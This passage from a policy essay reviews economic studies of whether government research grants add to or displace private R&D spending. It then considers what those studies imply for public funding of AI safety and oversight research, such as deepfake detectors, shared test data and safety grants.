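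The first grant raised a firm's later patents, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250%, its revenue by about 15% and its number of employees by about 19%. An early draft of the research, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reported that a grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

Giving 100 firms $150,000 each costs $15 million and leads nine more of them to attract investors, or about $1.7 million of public money per additional firm. If those nine firms raise more than $1.7 million each on average, the grants draw in more private money than they cost. But an investor who backs one of them may pass over another start-up, and comparing grant winners with unsuccessful applicants can't show whether total investment rose.

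The second grant was nearly seven times as large but did much less. It doubled a firm's weighted patents, but Howell found no clear effect on jobs, revenue or wages. The patent result may also be an overestimate, because each competition had too few applicants for her to compare firms near the cutoff. Howell partly explains the grant's weaker effect in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Almost 40% of first-round winners didn't apply for the second grant, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules excluded firms that were majority-owned by investors or had changed their business strategy.

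Government awards seem to help firms through the money itself rather than by signaling quality to investors, which a certificate could do more cheaply. Santoleri et al. studied a European scheme for small firms and found that those given a "quality stamp" but no money did no better afterward. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, also doubts that certification explains the American results, and finds stronger effects among firms that were short of money.

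### Letting firms choose the problem

A funder also has to decide how closely to specify what it wants. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) stud
ies two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran at the same time. A conventional competition might ask for a particular electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In an open competition, a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

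Three evaluators scored each proposal in both kinds of competition, so the researchers could again compare firms on either side of the award cutoff. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by 12 percentage points, when the average chance was under 7%. It also raised the chance of a later military contract outside the small-business programme by 11 points and the chance of a patent by 9. A conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, though it did make a firm more likely to win another small-business award. The conventional competitions therefore seem to have produced regular applicants more than new technology.

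Open competitions attracted younger firms, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. Firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions also did better with open awards, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific. Howell and colleagues think a successful open project shows investors that a very large customer, the American military, is interested. A government that funds detectors for newsrooms can't offer that, because newsrooms have much smaller budgets.

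### Defence budgets and private research

These studies measure what happened to firms, but not directly how much private money went into research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses changes in defence spending to study private research spending. Governments usually raise or cut defence budgets because of events such as the end of the Cold War or the attacks of 11 September 2001, not because a particular industry has promising ideas.

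The researchers took each country's change in defence research spending and divided it among industries according to their usual shares. When defence budgets grew, this method predicted a large rise for aerospace and almost none for textiles. The researchers then checked whether private research in each industry followed the prediction. They used 23 years of data on 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and also studied more than 12,000 French firms.

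When public research money for an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research in that industry rose by 5% to 6% the following year. At average levels of spending, each extra public dollar drew in about $6 of private research money. This figure is high because private research budgets are much larger than public ones on average. In American aerospace, where the government pays for a lot of research, the same estimate implies that $3.0 billion of defence research drew in $1.9 billion of private research money, or 64 cents per dollar.

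Each public euro led the French firms to spend about 85 cents more of their own money on research. The margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about €1.80, so there is good reason to doubt that the firms cut their own spending by anything like the amount of the subsidy, but the study can't establish that they added much.

Another explanation is that aircraft makers expected to sell more planes after 2001 and would have expanded their research without any subsidy. Moretti and colleagues tested this using non-research defence spending, such as soldiers' pay, and found that it didn't predict private research. That makes the explanation less likely, though they couldn't rule it out. They also caution that their results don't mean that defence research is the best way to encourage innovation. The journal version (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) has the same headline estimate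 of 5% to 6%.

### Gains to firms that got no grant

Comparing firms that won grants with firms that lost can miss effects on everyone else. The comparison understates a grant's benefit if a losing firm learns from the winner's research, and overstates it if the winner hires away the loser's engineers. A study for the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, therefore compared whole classes of technology, such as solar panels and batteries. Cohen et al. (2026) conclude that energy grants to small firms can also encourage related innovation at other firms.

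Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used a similar method to study medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, is made up of institutes that each cover a disease or a part of the body. Each institute funds applications in order of their scores until its money runs out. The researchers looked at applications near this cutoff. By luck, some research areas had more of these borderline applications funded than others, and so got a windfall.

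They then counted patents by drug and biotechnology companies in each area, including patents that didn't build directly on NIH research. If public money had caused companies to abandon their own projects, the missing patents would have lowered the count. Instead, the count rose by 2.7 patents for every extra $10 million in NIH funding. Half of the patents that came from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so a study of only the targeted disease would have missed them.

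Patents are an imperfect measure because some are worth a fortune and many almost nothing. They also don't show how much the companies spent. But the result is good evidence that, in medicine, public research produced more private inventions than it displaced.

### Evidence of displacement

Wallsten's own study of 513 firms that had applied for the larger, second-stage SBIR grants between 1990 and 1992 reached the opposite conclusion. Each grant was worth about $500,000 and reduced the firm's own research spending by about $530,000. The firms seem to have taken the government's money and used their own for something else. The grants had no effect on employment.

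Wallsten used the size of each agency's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) budget to estimate the effect of grants. Comparing winners with losers would have been misleading, because firms that do more research also win more grants. Agencies have to spend their SBIR budgets, so firms in fields whose agencies have larger budgets win more grants for reasons unrelated to their own plans.

The dollar-for-dollar estimate is very uncertain. It comes from just 81 observations, because only publicly traded firms had to disclose their research spending. The margin of error runs from about 15 cents to about $2 of lost private research spending per public dollar. Publicly traded firms can also raise money by selling shares, so they are less likely than start-ups to need a grant.

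This makes his results easier to reconcile with Howell's. She thinks awards in both the energy and the Air Force programmes displaced private investment among larger firms that won many of them. The effect of a first-phase energy grant on patents also fell by about 20% with each award the firm had already won. In Wallsten's sample, 61 firms each received more than ten awards in three years. The two economists disagree about the average effect of SBIR mostly because they studied different firms and different sizes of grant.

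### When the money goes into pay

Public money can also displace private research by raising researchers' pay, even if no one cuts a budget. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes to pay and that the number of qualified researchers can't grow quickly. When the US government spent more on research, scientists' pay rose significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was useful for defence.

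Suppose a country has 100 specialists in monitoring AI agents and employers spend £20 million a year on their salaries, or £200,000 each. The government then offers £2 million a year for more of this work. If nobody else has the skills, employers bid salaries up to £220,000 and the same 100 people do the same amount of research. Total spending is 10% higher, so the funding would look like a success in a study of budgets. If five people join from other fields, 105 people share £22 million, at about £209,500 each. The government's £2 million would have covered ten more researchers at the original salary, but the field gains only five.

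Goolsbee estimates that conventional measures may overstate the benefits of research funding by 30% to 50% because of this effect. Higher pay also raises costs for firms that receive no public money. The article *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that have to pay more for electrical engineers because the government is hiring them too.

Moretti and colleagues found that increases in public research money went with large increases in the number of research workers and much smaller increases in their pay. Their clearest results on this point are correlations, so they don't refute Goolsbee. But people can retrain or move from another country, so higher pay probably absorbs less of the money in a large industry over several years than in a small speciality over one year.

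### What the newer reviews and studies add

Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviewed about 20 years of studies and concluded that both grants and tax credits generally lead companies to spend more of their own money on research. Business Finland, which funded the project, is a public agency that gives companies research grants, so it had an interest in the answer. Still, Fornaro reports many unfavourable results.

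Earlier surveys were more mixed. A 2014 survey reported that around 60% of studies found crowding in, while the rest found crowding out or no clear effect. A 2016 survey pooled 52 studies and allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results. It rejected crowding out but found that private spending responded only weakly to public money. A cautious government should therefore expect a typical £10 million grant to yield somewhat more than £10 million of research, but shouldn't count on £15 million.

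Fornaro also describes several studies from 2025. European companies raised their own research spending when they were close, in location and technology, to publicly funded groups of academics. Brazil's public farm research centres led to new work on local soils and crops without displacing other institutions' research. During the American space race, related industries grew and patented more, but each dollar of spending added only about 40 cents to economic output.

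A 2026 Finnish study found that application costs made direct research grants a net loss to society, while tax credits produced a net gain. Judging by Howell's figures, application costs could be a serious problem in America too. An application can take one or two employees two months. If all 11 firms in a typical competition spent that long and each employee's time cost $10,000 a month, together they would spend between $220,000 and $440,000 competing for about $255,000 in first grants. Some of that work would help firms plan their research, but a short application form might still be one of the cheapest ways to improve a grant scheme.

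Many of the benefits also go abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, estimate that the United States captures only about half of the productivity gains from its public non-defence research. They think openly published science is one of the main ways these gains spread. Research on testing AI models could spread the same way, which would add to free riding between governments.

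### How far this applies to AI oversight

The firms that gained most from American grants were young and short of money. Many makers of deepfake detectors fit that description much better than a leading AI developer does. But investors have readily funded companies that secure AI systems, so some start-ups that resemble the energy firms Howell studied may not need public money to get started.

Pay is a bigger concern here than in most fields. Few people know how to study an advanced model for signs of deception, and AI companies already offer them far more than Britain's AI Security Institute can. A grant that lets a university outbid a company for one of these people moves the research to the university without adding to it. The grant may still help if the university publishes what the company would have kept secret. Grants that train new students or bring in people from other fields should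 add more research.

But much of the cost of AI research is computing, and a national grant scheme is too small to raise the world price of computing. Goolsbee's problem therefore applies mainly to the part of a grant that pays salaries.

Shared data and tests are among the most promising things for a government to fund, because they lower costs for every firm. Suppose a collection of real-world deepfakes costs £2 million to build, and each of six companies could earn an extra £1.5 million by spending £500,000 to improve a detector with it. No company will build the collection alone, since it would spend £2.5 million to earn £1.5 million. If the government builds it, all six have a reason to invest, and the £2 million of public money leads to £3 million of private spending.

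The Air Force results also suggest that governments should be careful not to specify tools too narrowly. A competition for software that reads an AI agent's written reasoning would exclude a team with a better way to catch a misbehaving agent. The government might also pay for software that soon becomes less useful, since models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Tests are an exception, because their results are comparable only if everyone takes the same one.

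### Would AI companies cut their own safety work?

Some people who follow AI safety funding worry that grants mostly save money for AI companies. On this view, a company does as much safety work as its customers, its reputation and the threat of regulation make worthwhile, so it does less when grants pay outsiders to do some of that work.

For example, suppose that to keep its business customers, a developer needs to spend £30 million on filters against dangerous requests. A charity then spends £5 million on published university research that achieves part of the same improvement. The developer now spends £25 million, and its filters are no better than they would have been. Its rivals can save money too. The banks in Varian's model of shared effort respond to public help in the same way.

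A second version of the argument is that a grant that prevents small failures could reduce later spending on safety, because visible failures alarm the public and lead companies and governments to spend more. Heartbleed gives this some support, since technology companies paid for OpenSSL's upkeep only after that disaster. But the argument is a poor reason to leave a known fault unfixed, because accidents hurt people, governments may respond to them badly, and the first serious failure of a very powerful AI system might be too harmful to learn from.

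The usual reply is that public money can't displace spending that companies would never have made. A developer has little commercial reason to fund a mathematical language for describing safe behaviour, a public comparison that might favour its rivals, or research on a failure that no customer has seen. Displacement should therefore be greatest for work close to today's products, such as cheaper filters or chatbots that make fewer embarrassing mistakes, and much smaller for basic research and for tests that a company would rather nobody ran.

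Evidence from universities supports part of this reply. Howell and four colleagues studied what happened to researchers at 22 American universities when federal funding in their field fell. Private companies replaced some of the money, but the researchers published less, especially basic work, and were about half as likely to start a high-tech company. They were also twice as likely to be named an inventor on a patent, probably because companies wanted to own the results. So even if AI companies replaced every pound of a cancelled safety grant, they might pay for research that fewer people could use.

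Outside research can also lead a company to do more research itself. According to *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), companies tend to publish more science and employ more scientists after outsiders have built on their earlier work. This company-level result is only a correlation, and a promising field would attract both companies and outside researchers anyway. In AI safety, the effect may depend on whether outsiders produce a finished filter, which leaves a developer with less to do, or a new way of getting past its filters, which gives it more work.

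Another problem with paying companies directly is that they may relabel other costs as research. Fornaro describes a study of Chinese tax breaks for research, which raised research spending but also led firms to do this. An AI developer could easily relabel commercial work as safety research, because training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

No study appears to have measured how public or charitable grants change what AI companies spend on safety. Developers rarely publish a separate figure for that spending, and they may not all define it the same way. Research on other industries drew on hundreds or thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Even the full £27 million of Britain's Alignment Project would be hard to detect in the accounts of a company that spends billions of pounds a year.

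Researchers could compare topics instead of companies. The Alignment Project could list the topics of the proposals it funded and of those it narrowly rejected. Researchers could then count how many of the leading developers' staff published on each topic before and after the grants. If that number fell for the funded topics but not for the others, that would suggest the grants had displaced the developers' own work. Developers could make the test much better by reporting how many people they have working on each topic, since they don't publish all their work.
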